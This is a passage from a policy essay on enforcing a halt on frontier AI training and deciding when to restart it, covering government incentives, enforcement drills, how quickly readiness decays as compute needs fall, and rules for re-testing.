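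Some governments might prefer the halt to continue. A country whose companies were behind could use the time to improve its chip industry, and it could delay the restart by deliberately failing its drills. Finke notes that an actor may try to keep an agreement in force even after safe development becomes possible. Independent evaluators would prevent a government from vetoing good results, but they couldn't make it perform well. The agreement could keep the failing country at the lower limit while raising it for the others. That might work against a medium-sized state, but China or the United States would probably withdraw rather than watch its rival train larger models. A restart will therefore need political agreement between those two countries, whatever the test results.

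Pressure to restart may be stronger. AI companies would profit from a restart, and Finke expects them to work hard to satisfy the wording of a condition regardless of its purpose. For example, if a law required only a working stop order, one that officials had tested on a single rack of chips might satisfy it.

Stronger enforcement also gives governments more power to abuse. A government that can shut down any large data centre in a day could do so to punish a company that had criticised it. Prompt court review, compensation and published reasons would reduce this risk, but no safeguard removes it.

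However, weak enforcement could eventually lead to even more intrusive controls. Barnett explains that if someone trains a dangerous model, governments may have to monitor even the small clusters that can run it and check what people use them for. Stopping the training run would require power over far fewer people.

The most serious objection to the timing is that governments must enforce a halt from its first day. The MIRI draft gives them 120 days to bring chips into declared sites, long enough for the example cluster to complete a 100-day run. Scher and colleagues mention a faster alternative in which governments would secure sites of more than 100,000 H100-equivalents within ten days and those above 10,000 in the next 30. Al Ramiah and colleagues likewise treat technical containment, chip tracing and regulatory authority as requirements for a pause itself.

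Governments should therefore have basic stop orders and inspections ready before a halt begins, but they will need more when training resumes. During a halt, all frontier training runs are forbidden, so inspectors only have to check that none is taking place. After a restart, they have to tell forbidden runs from permitted ones, and a violator can pass off its chip purchases and hiring as part of permitted work. Political will may also be weaker by then. Barnett argues that leaders worried enough to stop their own AI development would probably be worried enough to enforce the halt. Leaders who have just decided that training is safe enough to resume may be less willing to threaten violators.

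### How readiness decays

A response that passes its drills this year may be too slow next year, because developers need less and less compute for the same result. Barnett cites estimates that the amount falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If it falls by a factor of g, a run that now lasts L days on a given cluster will take L/g^t days after t years. A response that takes R days from the start of the run becomes too slow after

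t = ln(L/R)/ln g

With L at 100 days and R at 37, the results are:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | 37-day response becomes too slow after | 10,000 chips can do the 100-day run after |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 | 11 months | 25 months |
| Factor of 10 | 5 months | 12 months |
| Factor of 60 | 3 months | 7 months |

The last column shows when the example run would fit into a site that satellites might miss. Good results from drills at declared sites would be little help there.

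Barnett rates weak deterrence and enforcement as reversible, because governments can rebuild both, but considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse. He also thinks that a halt lasting more than a few months would probably need some restrictions on AI research. A restart that let companies resume that research would make the problem worse, since they could learn from each permitted run how to do the next one with less compute.

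A re-testing rule would need to base its interval on the fastest plausible rate of progress. If inspectors tested at half the time in the table's middle column, they would hold a drill about every five months if the compute needed falls threefold a year, and every six weeks if it falls sixtyfold. To find out which rate is closer to the actual one, inspectors could repeat a standard training task with the best known methods and record how many FLOP it took. Developers would have to tell inspectors confidentially about unpublished improvements, or the measurement would always be out of date.

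Events such as a more efficient training method, a new generation of chips or the discovery of a hidden cluster should trigger a new test at once. The discovery of a gap in the rules should too. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes how the institute tightened its definition of a chip cluster after a review found that violators could spread training across many small sites.

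The rule also needs a consequence that takes effect without a vote. Permission for each stage could expire unless evaluators certify that the latest drill succeeded. If it expired, operators would have to save their work and reduce their clusters to the last size that governments had shown they could control. A missed drill should count as a failed one, because a government might hesitate to schedule a drill that could idle billions of dollars' worth of chips.

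Frequent testing can't preserve a compute limit forever. Barnett expects such limits to become infeasible if people can train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer chip.
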